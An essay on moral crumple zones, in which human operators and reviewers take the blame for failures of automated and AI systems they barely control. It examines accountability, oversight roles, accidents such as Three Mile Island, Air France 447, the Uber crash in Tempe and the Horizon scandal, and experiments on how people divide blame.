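# Moral crumple zones and the strain of accountability without control in review roles

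## What is a moral crumple zone?

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over what the system did. Suppose a hospital introduces a chatbot that recommends medicines, and tells a nurse to approve each recommendation before it takes effect. She cannot see how the chatbot arrived at its advice, has about a minute for each patient, and cannot take the chatbot out of service. One day it recommends a drug that the patient must not have. She approves it, and the patient falls seriously ill. The nurse, now the "human in the loop", takes the blame for not catching the error. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from older disasters such as Chernobyl, uses a case much like this one.

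The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when a whole system malfunctions (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). She presented an early version of the paper in 2015 at We Robot, a conference on robotics law and policy, and posted a preprint in April 2016, three years before the journal article came out.

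A car's crumple zone is the part of the body that engineers design to fold up in a crash, absorbing the impact to protect the driver. Elish's metaphor reverses the roles. In a moral crumple zone, the human takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. People go on thinking that the system is sound and that the person nearest to it was at fault. In her account, this can happen by accident or by intention.

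Elish's main cases are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the crash of Air France Flight 447 and the death of a pedestrian struck by a self-driving Uber test car. She draws on accident reports and press coverage, and limits her claim to cultural perceptions of blame, mostly American ones, leaving legal liability aside. The people at the centre of these cases were operators, who ran or watched a machine in real time. The cases cannot show whether the idea also applies to reviewers, who check a system's outputs and approve, change or reject them.

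### Control and accountability

*Taming Artificial Intelligence*, a theoretical paper by Grote, Parker and Crowston on who should answer for AI systems, takes its notion of control from psychology. A person has control when she can see what is going on (transparency), tell what will follow (predictability) and affect what happens (influence). Authority, the formal power to change, reject or stop a decision, supplies only part of the influence. The nurse has some authority, since she may refuse a recommendation, but without information or time she has no good way to decide when to use it.

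In management research, "control" can also mean an organisation's hold over its employees. A nurse with targets, logs and a supervisor may be under a great deal of this kind of control while having hardly any control herself.

The standard definition of accountability comes from the political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a study of European governance. He defines it as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only supplying information. The consequences can include a fine, a disciplinary measure, bad publicity or a ruined career. The forum might be a superior, a court, a professional tribunal or a journalist, and one actor often faces several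 forums with different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. For example, a hospital manager may want the queue cleared by noon, while a disciplinary tribunal a year later will want to know why the nurse did not open the patient's file.

People are held accountable after they act, but they anticipate the judgement and adjust what they do. So one would expect accountability to shape even the work of reviewers who never make a serious mistake.

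A person may have to answer for something she could not control, as the nurse does, or may control something without having to answer for it. Grote and colleagues object to both on practical grounds, because control enables people to prevent harm and accountability motivates them to do so. If one person has control and another is accountable, the first has less reason to prevent harm, and the second wants to prevent it but cannot.

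Passing accountability down without passing on control can produce both mismatches at once. The chatbot's developer decides how much testing it gets, and the hospital's managers decide how many recommendations a nurse must clear in an hour. Suppose the developer's contract disclaims responsibility for any harm from use, and the hospital's policy names the nurse as the final check. The developer and managers keep all their control but pass the accountability to the nurse, who gains no control in return. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes the same pattern in AI products generally, in which providers disclaim later harms and the phrase "human-in-the-loop" shifts liability to users and contractors.

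A mismatch between accountability and control can also arise without anyone shifting blame. Grote and colleagues point out that even the developers of systems that learn from data have less control over them than the makers of older machines had over theirs. When Google's image-recognition software labelled Black people as gorillas, the company reportedly responded by blocking the category. Outsiders could not tell whether its engineers had been unable to find a better fix or had not been given the resources. In the first case, the people at the top lacked control too.

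### When is the blame misplaced?

An operator or reviewer can be at fault, so the concept is useful only if it doesn't excuse everyone who works with a machine. Philosophers usually name two conditions for deserving praise or blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) calls them the control condition (the person acted freely and with enough control) and the epistemic condition (the person was aware of what they were doing and what might follow). The encyclopedia's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists causal connection, knowledge and freedom to choose as three separate requirements.

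Writers on AI oversight tend to describe two conditions for moral responsibility, one causal and one epistemic. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) applies them to a person overseeing a delivery drone. To be morally responsible for a crash, the overseer must have caused or contributed to it, and must have understood why the drone was crashing and how to prevent it.

The nurse seems to meet the causal condition easily, since the drug would not have gone out without her approval. But if a refusal would only have sent the same recommendation to a colleague with the same screen, her approval made little difference. The epistemic condition is harder to meet, because she did not know the drug was dangerous for this patient. But ignorance does not always excuse. In the encyclopedia's example, a man presses a wall button, thinking it is a light switch, and starts a treadmill. A woman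 standing on it falls and breaks an arm. If he had thrown away the operating booklet unread, or ignored a warning sign above the button, most philosophers would say his ignorance does not fully excuse him, because he is to blame for it.

The same reasoning applies to a reviewer who could have checked and did not. The nurse deserves at least part of the blame if the patient's allergy was on the first page of the file and she had time to look, but not if she had no access to the file or only a minute to read forty pages. Approving without looking therefore does not by itself determine whether someone is a moral crumple zone. That also depends on how hard it would have been to check and whether a check could have revealed the error.

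People's own sense of responsibility follows these conditions only roughly. In an experiment by Faas and colleagues, 274 online participants monitored a simulated drone through ten critical situations, with seven seconds to choose an action in each. An AI system let some participants choose from all six possible actions and limited others to four, two or one. In the last round, every action led to a crash. Participants with one option felt less responsible, less knowledgeable and less causally involved than everyone else. The researchers found no difference in felt responsibility among those with two, four or six options.

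The participants were lay people in a simulation in which nobody could get hurt, so the result is weak evidence of how working overseers feel after an accident. Still, the lack of a difference between two options and six suggests that a reviewer with two buttons may feel fully answerable even when neither gives her much of a choice. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices. Participants could also reject every action on offer, but did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions, probably because rejecting everything could not have resolved the situation.

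### Scapegoats, many hands and responsibility gaps

In a moral crumple zone, as Elish uses the term, the structure of the system steers blame towards the nearest human, whereas a scapegoat can be anyone whom others find it convenient to blame. Her clearest example is aircraft certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Regulators certify the software, but nobody certifies its hand-over to the pilot. When the hand-over goes wrong, the pilot is the only component left that can have malfunctioned, and so is blamed without any manager having to look for a culprit.

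Moral crumple zones do not form around every automated system. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation treatment machine, massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s, and a New York Times headline attributed the error to a computer mistake. Elish gives two reasons why the technicians escaped blame. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault, and the technician at the console could tell that something was wrong only if a patient reported pain. These reasons suggest that a crumple zone is likely to form where an accident becomes news at once and someone could have stepped in, or appeared able to. A reviewer always appears able to step in, because the job is to approve or reject.

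The Therac-25 is also a standard example of the problem of many hands, a phrase that Bovens traces to the political theorist Dennis Thompson. The problem arises when so many people contribute to an outcome that an outsider cannot work out who did what. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports all contributed to the overdoses, and the engineers who analysed them found it hard to blame any one person. In a moral crumple zone, someone is blamed anyway, but it is the wrong person. Bovens describes several ways in which a forum can assign responsibility when many people are involved. In the hierarchical one, the minister or director takes all the blame before the outside world and deals with subordinates internally. A moral crumple zone reverses this arrangement, so that someone lower down takes the blame for those above.

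The "responsibility gap" is a more radical idea. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the less people can control or intervene in what complex computer systems do, the less anyone can reasonably hold them responsible for it. In the extreme case, nobody deserves the blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say the term covers several separate problems, and missing culpability is only one of them. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) goes further and argues that the gap reduces to the problem of many hands and collective agency.

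A moral crumple zone can exist on either view of the responsibility gap, because the term describes who gets blamed in practice, not who deserves it. If Matthias is right, the nurse takes blame that belongs to no one. If the gap is only a problem of many hands, she takes blame that belongs partly to others, who are then blamed too little. The second case seems to me more common in hospitals and offices, where somebody chose the system and set the workload.

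People can also be answerable for an outcome without being to blame for it. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that whoever sets an AI agent to work owes others an explanation of what it does, regardless of fault, because that person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. On this reasoning, the hospital and the developer have a good deal to answer for even if neither was negligent, while the nurse, who arrived after the time for precautions had passed, has much less.

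### Operators and reviewers

Human oversight is the assigned work of monitoring an automated system and intervening to prevent harm. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress that intervening requires both the understanding to recognize that something is wrong and the causal influence to do something about it. They warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so, which creates an illusion of human control. How this happens depends on the person's place in the process.

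*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a gate, where the system produces no effective decision until a human has acted, from a switch, where the system runs by itself and a human can step in. An operator who watches in real time, such as a safety driver, acts as a switch. The operator usually has little time to step in, because the machine may run for hours without trouble and then need a correction within seconds.

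A reviewer whose approval is a required step is a gate. She can in principle stop every error, and each decision bears her name. This makes her easy to blame afterwards, because the causal link between her approval and the harm is on file, whatever she was able to know. She tends to lack information, and often the time to gather it. Baum and Laux add that a person who must click "approve" on every case provides no oversight if she does so without real judgement (rubber-stamping), even when the process cannot continue without her click.

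A reviewer who checks decisions afterwards, from logs or samples, usually works under less time pressure but can influence only later decisions, not the ones she reads. Baum and Laux do not count a review as after the fact if a batch of decisions is held for it, because the reviewer can still stop them. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) studied eight university tutors who reviewed afterwards, reading students' conversations with an AI learning assistant and giving feedback on its answers. This kind of review will probably become more common with AI agents, which carry out long series of small actions. Baum, Kiener and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour. Its owner could approve every one, but the agent would then save her little work.

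The same person can hold more than one of these roles, and none of them is inherently a moral crumple zone. A required reviewer who has a full file, enough time and the power to make a binding refusal has both control and accountability, so she is to blame if she approves an obvious error.

Two claims about reviewers who are held accountable without having control remain to be tested. One is that the mismatch wears them out. Grote and colleagues list stress and reduced well-being among its risks, and the job demand-control model, an older theory of occupational stress, also suggests this effect. The other is that reviewers approve defensively because disagreeing with the system is riskier for them than agreeing with it. Fear of blame alone would not cause this. A nurse whose superiors punished only harmful approvals would refuse everything doubtful, so fear leads her to approve only where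 refusing is worse for her. Defensive approval may also make the strain harder to detect, since a reviewer who has stopped checking has less work and may look less worn out than a colleague who still reads every file.

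## Who was blamed in well-known accidents, and what could they have done?

Elish's three main cases concern operators, not reviewers, but they are useful because investigators worked out in unusual detail what each person could see and do. Some of the most important findings came out after Elish published her paper.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania partially melted down. According to Elish, two maintenance workers were trying to clear a clogged pipe at four in the morning when they accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, as it should have. But a relief valve that had opened to release pressure then jammed open, and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes couldn't supply more water because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier.

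The operators in the control room could see very little of this. No indicator showed that the valves were closed, and no gauge showed directly how much cooling water was left. They had to infer the amount from another tank, which stayed full throughout. With alarms going off, they concluded that the system had too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps that were still running, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

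Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident mainly to human error. An Associated Press story opened by claiming that the operators had made a small accident much worse because they did not know what the reactor was doing. Readers learned only at the end of the story that the plant's design was part of the reason the operators did not know. The presidential commission on the accident found systemic problems at the plant and recommended designing control rooms around the people who use them. But it also concluded that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if not for human failures.

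Elish writes that the operators lacked both the information and the authority to correct the problem. Her account supports the claim about information better than the one about authority. The operators couldn't see what was going on inside the reactor, but they had enough authority to override an automatic safety system, and they made the accident much worse by doing so. The managers, by contrast, had known for weeks that the filters kept clogging and had chosen not to shut the reactor down to fix them.

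### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked its Pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected because it cannot work without airspeed readings. The flight computers also switched from Normal Law to Alternate Law, a mode in which they no longer override commands that would stall the aircraft.

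An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the oncoming air at too steep an angle to hold it up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. One of the two junior pilots in the cockpit did the opposite and pulled back on his stick. A stall begins at about 10 degrees. The angle should have been about 3, but it reached 23 and later 41, which was so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The sticks' design also kept each pilot from feeling what the other was doing, and for a while one pushed forward as the other pulled back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

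These pilots had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. Elish accepts that they should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, since the plane was still above 30,000 feet more than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. But she argues that automation had left them badly prepared. Both junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbuses, where pilots mainly monitor the systems, and skills fade without use.

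French accident investigators reported in 2012 that the frozen sensors had started the events and that the crew's responses had ultimately led to the crash. They also listed training and the feedback from the aircraft's systems among the causes. American news outlets focused on the pilots. A CNN story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this plane. The certification rules count a handover to the pilot as correct functioning, so by those rules the autopilot had not malfunctioned. American regulations also make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computers do.

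On 21 May 2026, seventeen years after the crash, the Paris Court of Appeal moved the blame to the companies. It convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). It fined each company 225,000 euros, the maximum. The aviation magazine Airways reports that the court called the crash a "foretold catastrophe", which the companies could have prevented by acting sooner on known risks such as sensor icing and inadequate pilot training.

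A lower court had cleared both companies in 2023, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). Airbus (2026) said the conviction also contradicted the prosecutors' submissions and the investigating judges' 2019 decision to dismiss the case, and that it would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court. Air France said it would appeal too, and the appeals could prolong the case for years, according to Newsday (2026).

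The court's wording goes further than Elish, who attributed the accident to the interaction between the crew and the automation. It also seems to leave the pilots with no responsibility, although the investigators had described their errors at length. The two positions are partly compatible, because a company that fails to train its pilots for a foreseeable emergency may be responsible for the mistakes they make in it.

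### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. Elish had only a preliminary report to work from, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, later published a much fuller one, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

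The car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to look out for them.

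The software registered an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to then hold off hard braking for one second, in case the detection was wrong, and it gave the driver no alert during that second. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. The car still did not brake hard, because Uber had ruled out emergency braking where it could only soften a crash.

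Volvo's emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of her movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but an independent British organisation, Thatcham Research, got broadly similar results on a test track.

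Vasquez could have seen Herzberg without an alarm. The NTSB found that nothing blocked her view and that the street lighting was good enough. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the crash. Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again only one second before it. She had spent about a third of the drive looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put a phone, and her account was streaming a television show throughout.

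Her lawyers disputed part of this, saying she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). If so, she was still not watching the road, but her employer's messages were part of the reason.

The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the collision would have been difficult to avoid, as Jenkins (2018) reported in *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault for Its Self-Driving Car*. Her remarks shifted blame towards Herzberg, and Elish also quotes her as refusing to rule out charges against the safety driver.

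A year later, Polk (2019), the chief prosecutor of another Arizona county, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She had taken over the decision because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber. Her letter to that office did not explain her finding about Uber, but it recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

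The NTSB does not assign legal fault, but it named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more emphasis on the company. He called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

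Uber settled with Herzberg's family and faced no criminal charges. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, as the law journal article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for sending her out without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

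Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log unusual events. It then gave both tasks to one person, who had to look away from the road to use a tablet. Vasquez was not using the tablet at the time of the crash, so the extra task did not directly distract her. But a colleague in the next seat could have seen Herzberg or reminded Vasquez to look up.

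### The Post Office Horizon scandal

The British Post Office scandal is closer to desk-based review. In 1999 the Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in branches run by sub-postmasters, most of whom were self-employed. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded that the sub-postmaster make up the difference. More than 900 people were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon data, and the Post Office itself brought most of the prosecutions.

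The sub-postmasters had to sign off the accounts that Horizon produced, although they did not oversee the system. They could count their cash and check lists of transactions, but they could not inspect the software and did not know that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch records remotely. Anyone who disputed a figure had little to rely on except a telephone helpline, and anyone who signed accounts they believed to be wrong risked a charge of false accounting. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

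In December 2019, the High Court ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions by statute in 2024. The following year, the public inquiry concluded that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

Bethany Growns, Jeff Kukucka and colleagues surveyed 101 people whom the Post Office had wrongly accused or convicted, and published the results in 2024 as *The Post Office Scandal in the United Kingdom*. About two thirds reported clinically significant symptoms of post-traumatic stress, and more than half reported such symptoms of depression. The participants were volunteers, and many had also lost their businesses, savings and standing in their communities. The survey is evidence of how badly false blame can harm people, but it cannot show how much strain comes from working under the threat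 of it.

### What makes a crumple zone likely to form?

The people in these cases had quite different amounts of control. The table also includes the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose technicians were not blamed.

| Case | Information | Authority | Time | Early blame | Later findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | No direct reading of the cooling water, and a misleading substitute | Could override the automatic pumps | Hours | Operators | Human failures, poor control room design and systemic problems at the plant |
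| Therac-25 | An error message suggesting that no dose had been given | Could halt or repeat treatment | None before the first overdose | Manufacturer | Software error, among other causes |
| Air France 447 | Many alarms, some of them misleading | Could fly the aircraft manually | About four minutes | Pilots | Investigators cited sensors, crew and training; an appeal court held both companies solely responsible |
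| Uber, Tempe | A clear view of the road, but almost no warning from the car | Could brake or steer at any moment | Two to four seconds | Pedestrian and safety driver | Driver's inattention as probable cause, with Uber's failings contributing |
| Horizon | Cash and transaction lists, but not the software | Could dispute a figure but not correct it | Often weeks or months | Sub-postmasters | Bugs could cause false shortfalls |

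With the Therac-25, a technician who typed certain commands quickly could trigger a dose of radiation while the screen showed an error suggesting that the machine had delivered none. The technician would then repeat the treatment. Elish draws from this case the condition that the machine has not plainly malfunctioned, since a malfunction makes it harder to blame the person using it. The Therac-25 failed to do what its designers intended, whereas the systems at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447 largely worked as designed. Elish's other two conditions are immediate publicity and an operator who seems able to step in.

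Horizon fits only one of these conditions well. The sub-postmasters appeared able to prevent the losses because they were in charge of the cash. But the early cases got hardly any publicity, and the Post Office pursued people branch by branch for years before most of the public had heard of the problem. An employer that holds the records and can punish people can assign blame without publicity. This matters for reviewers because most of their mistakes will never make the news.

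Horizon also malfunctioned, which on Elish's account should have protected the sub-postmasters. The case differs from the Therac-25 in what people knew when they assigned blame. Investigators had already traced the Therac-25 overdoses to the manufacturer when the public learned of them, whereas the Post Office kept insisting that Horizon was reliable. In Tempe, the police chief spoke the day after the crash, and the NTSB's first account of the software failures came two months later. So the condition probably needs rewording to say that a crumple zone is likely to form when nobody has yet established, or admitted, that the machine was at fault.

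Five cases cannot settle this, particularly since Elish picked hers to illustrate the idea. The headlines she quotes also don't show how most readers divided the blame, which is easier to test in experiments.

### Dividing the blame

In Tempe, prosecutors considered Uber and Vasquez separately, and charged only her. An American civil jury can often divide responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer by percentages, as one did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to keep watching the road. McGee reached for his dropped phone, and the car went through a junction and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend.

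In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Tesla's share of the damages was about $243 million, including punitive damages. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he had been pressing the accelerator and had taken his eyes off the road. It said it would appeal.

The jury still put most of the blame on the driver, but not all of it. Criminal cases against drivers leave less room to divide blame in this way. In California, prosecutors charged a driver with vehicular manslaughter after his Tesla, also on Autopilot, ran a red light in December 2019 and killed two people. NHPR describes this as apparently the first felony case against someone using a partially automated driving system. Who takes the blame may therefore depend partly on whether the case is civil or criminal. Britain has legislated to give users of authorised self-driving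 cars immunity for the way the car drives.

### Did the operators deserve the blame?

An obvious objection to Elish is that the people in her main cases made serious mistakes. The operators at Three Mile Island turned off pumps that the reactor needed. The pilots of Flight 447 failed to carry out a basic recovery procedure. Vasquez's main task was to watch the road, and she was not watching it. Uber's rules also banned her from using a phone.

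The objection is strongest in Vasquez's case. She had a clear view, could take control just by touching the brake or the wheel, and had enough time to do so. It is hard to argue that she was blamed for something she could have done little to prevent, so her case is a weaker example of a moral crumple zone than Elish's paper suggests.

The usual reply is that Uber gave Vasquez a task that people predictably fail at. The NTSB concluded that humans are very poor at watching automated systems for failures, and that they get worse as the systems get better. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, finds it inexplicable that the NTSB recognised that drivers in this position would lose vigilance, yet named her as the probable cause.

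This reply proves less than it seems to, because a safety driver's attention will inevitably wander at times, but nobody has to look down at a phone. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash predictable and still held that the driver had known the rule and broken it. Both can be true, because an employer should expect some behaviour from its workforce that each worker may still be able to avoid. Uber had good reason to expect phone use. Its supervisors rarely checked the footage from the driver-facing cameras, yet in less than a year they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule. The company fired nine, retrained the other nine, and kept relying on drivers to catch what the software missed.

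Elish's argument holds up best as a claim about how blame is shared out. Only Vasquez has a criminal conviction, although she had just a few seconds in which she could have prevented the crash, while Uber had months and several ways to do so. After the crash, Uber took steps it could have taken earlier. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on, put a second person back in the car, installed cameras that alert the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away, and rewrote the software so that it no longer discarded an object's earlier positions. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before impact and avoided Herzberg without the driver's help. Hindsight makes such fixes look easier than they were, but Uber had chosen to remove the second person and accept the loss of Volvo's braking.

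The same reasoning applies to the earlier accidents. The pilots' errors do not explain why the plane still had sensors that Airbus knew could ice up, and the operators' errors do not explain why their control room had no direct reading of the cooling water. A person can be in a moral crumple zone and still have made a real mistake. The mistake may even make the crumple zone more effective, because investigators and the public then have a true explanation and may stop looking for others.

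## Do people blame the human more than the machine or its makers?

Elish inferred from headlines and official reports that the public blames the nearest human. Researchers can test this more directly by describing the same accident to participants and changing one detail, such as whether a person or a computer was driving. The participants are mostly lay people judging invented cases, so the results are better evidence about public opinion and juries than about employers or disciplinary tribunals.

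### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked 1,754 people across three studies about a car that hits and kills a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a standby driver, whose job was to step in if the main driver made an error. Either could be a human or the car's own software. Participants rated how much blame each driver deserved and how far each had caused the death. The researchers pooled the two ratings because they barely differed.

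In some versions only the standby driver made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian whom the main driver would have missed. In the first two studies, the driver at fault then scored around 80 and the other around 20. It made no significant difference which of them was human.

In other versions, where the main driver failed to swerve and the standby driver failed to step in, participants blamed the human more than the machine. In the second study, when the car drove and a human stood by, as in a Tesla on Autopilot, the human scored about 70 and the machine about 60. When the human drove and the car stood by, the gap was wider, at 73 to 49. The machine's score combines ratings of the car and of the company behind it, so these figures do not separate the two.

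The gap seems to come mainly from people being more lenient toward the machine. A fully self-driving car that failed to swerve scored about 76, compared with 60 for a car that made the same mistake while a human stood by. This is the closest experimental match to Elish's metaphor, because the presence of a person who also erred was enough to reduce the blame placed on the technology. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of the software do not explain the gap. The difference disappeared in the third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

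Peng Liu of Tianjin University and his colleagues seem to have found the opposite, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver* (2021). They described crashes of partly automated cars caused by either the automation or the human driver. Participants blamed the automation and its manufacturer for automation-caused crashes more than they blamed the driver for driver-caused ones. They also thought that victims of automation-caused crashes should get more compensation, and judged those crashes more severe, whether the victim was injured or killed. The researchers attribute this to the stronger negative feelings that such crashes arouse.

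The two findings mostly concern different situations. Each of Liu's crashes had a single cause, whereas Awad and colleagues found extra blame for the human only when both drivers had erred. The findings do conflict for crashes with one cause, where Awad and colleagues found equal blame and Liu found more for the machine. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites another experiment by Franklin and colleagues, in which participants blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. These results count against any general claim that people protect technology at the expense of its operators. But in *Benavides v. Tesla*, where the driver and Autopilot had both failed to stop, the jury also put the larger share of blame on the driver.

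Blame also depends on which parties people are told about. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), researchers added a developer to a story about a person using an AI system. The developer had either ignored evaluation results for profit or run no evaluations. Participants then rated the user as less of a cause of the harm, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed. The user's ratings fell more when the AI had moderate autonomy than when it had little.

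This lends some support to Elish's concern about news coverage. Someone who stops reading a story before it discusses the design has fewer people to divide the blame among. Hearing about a developer does not stop people from blaming the user, though. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants found fault with the person using the AI in every scenario, most often for not understanding what the system could do. Some blamed the programmer instead. Participants who knew more about AI often pointed to badly written prompts, so experts may judge users as harshly as lay people do.

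### Reviewers who disagree with an AI

A radiologist who uses AI is often a reviewer, since the software gives a finding and the radiologist decides whether to accept it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) summarises an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues on how jurors might judge such a radiologist. More than 1,300 lay people read about two malpractice suits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, an abnormality in the chest of a patient who died after a delay in treatment. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and what the AI had found.

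In the brain case, the radiologist missed the bleed in every version of the story. Just over 56 percent of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three quarters did when the AI had found it.

In that last result, the AI was right and the radiologist overruled it, so it is not quite a moral crumple zone. The version in which both missed the bleed is closer, because the system failed and the human did not catch the failure. In that version, the AI took hardly any of the blame, and the radiologist was blamed only slightly less than one who had worked alone.

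When participants learned how often the AI wrongly cleared scans, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third. Bernstein suspects that people otherwise assume AI gets everything right. If so, a system's good reputation makes its reviewer look worse, and telling jurors about the system's errors helps correct this.

A second experiment by the same group, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, used the same brain case, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. In both versions, the AI correctly flagged the scan but the radiologist missed the bleed. The patient then received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, and in the other, both before and after.

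In the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (75 percent) sided with the patient after a single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (53 percent) after two readings. The lower figure is close to the 56 percent in the earlier experiment for a radiologist without AI, so the first, independent reading may have removed most of the penalty for disagreeing. The comparison is rough because the samples were different.

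The researchers did not test why the second reading helped. Jurors may have rewarded the extra care, or taken the first reading as evidence that the radiologist had formed an independent view. Either way, a second reading takes time, and a reviewer with a quota of scans usually cannot decide to read each one twice.

Participants in both experiments could blame only the radiologist, not the hospital or the software company. The results therefore show how an AI changes the blame a human receives, but not whether the human receives more than the maker. No radiologist in the experiments acted on a false alarm. A patient who had needless tests because a radiologist deferred to the AI might also sue, and jurors might judge that radiologist harshly too.

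*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) looked at treatment instead of diagnosis. Its scenario came from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), an American experiment with 2,000 adults. In it, a hospital's AI recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one for a woman with ovarian cancer. Her doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and she comes to harm. Participants imagined deciding her lawsuit and rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

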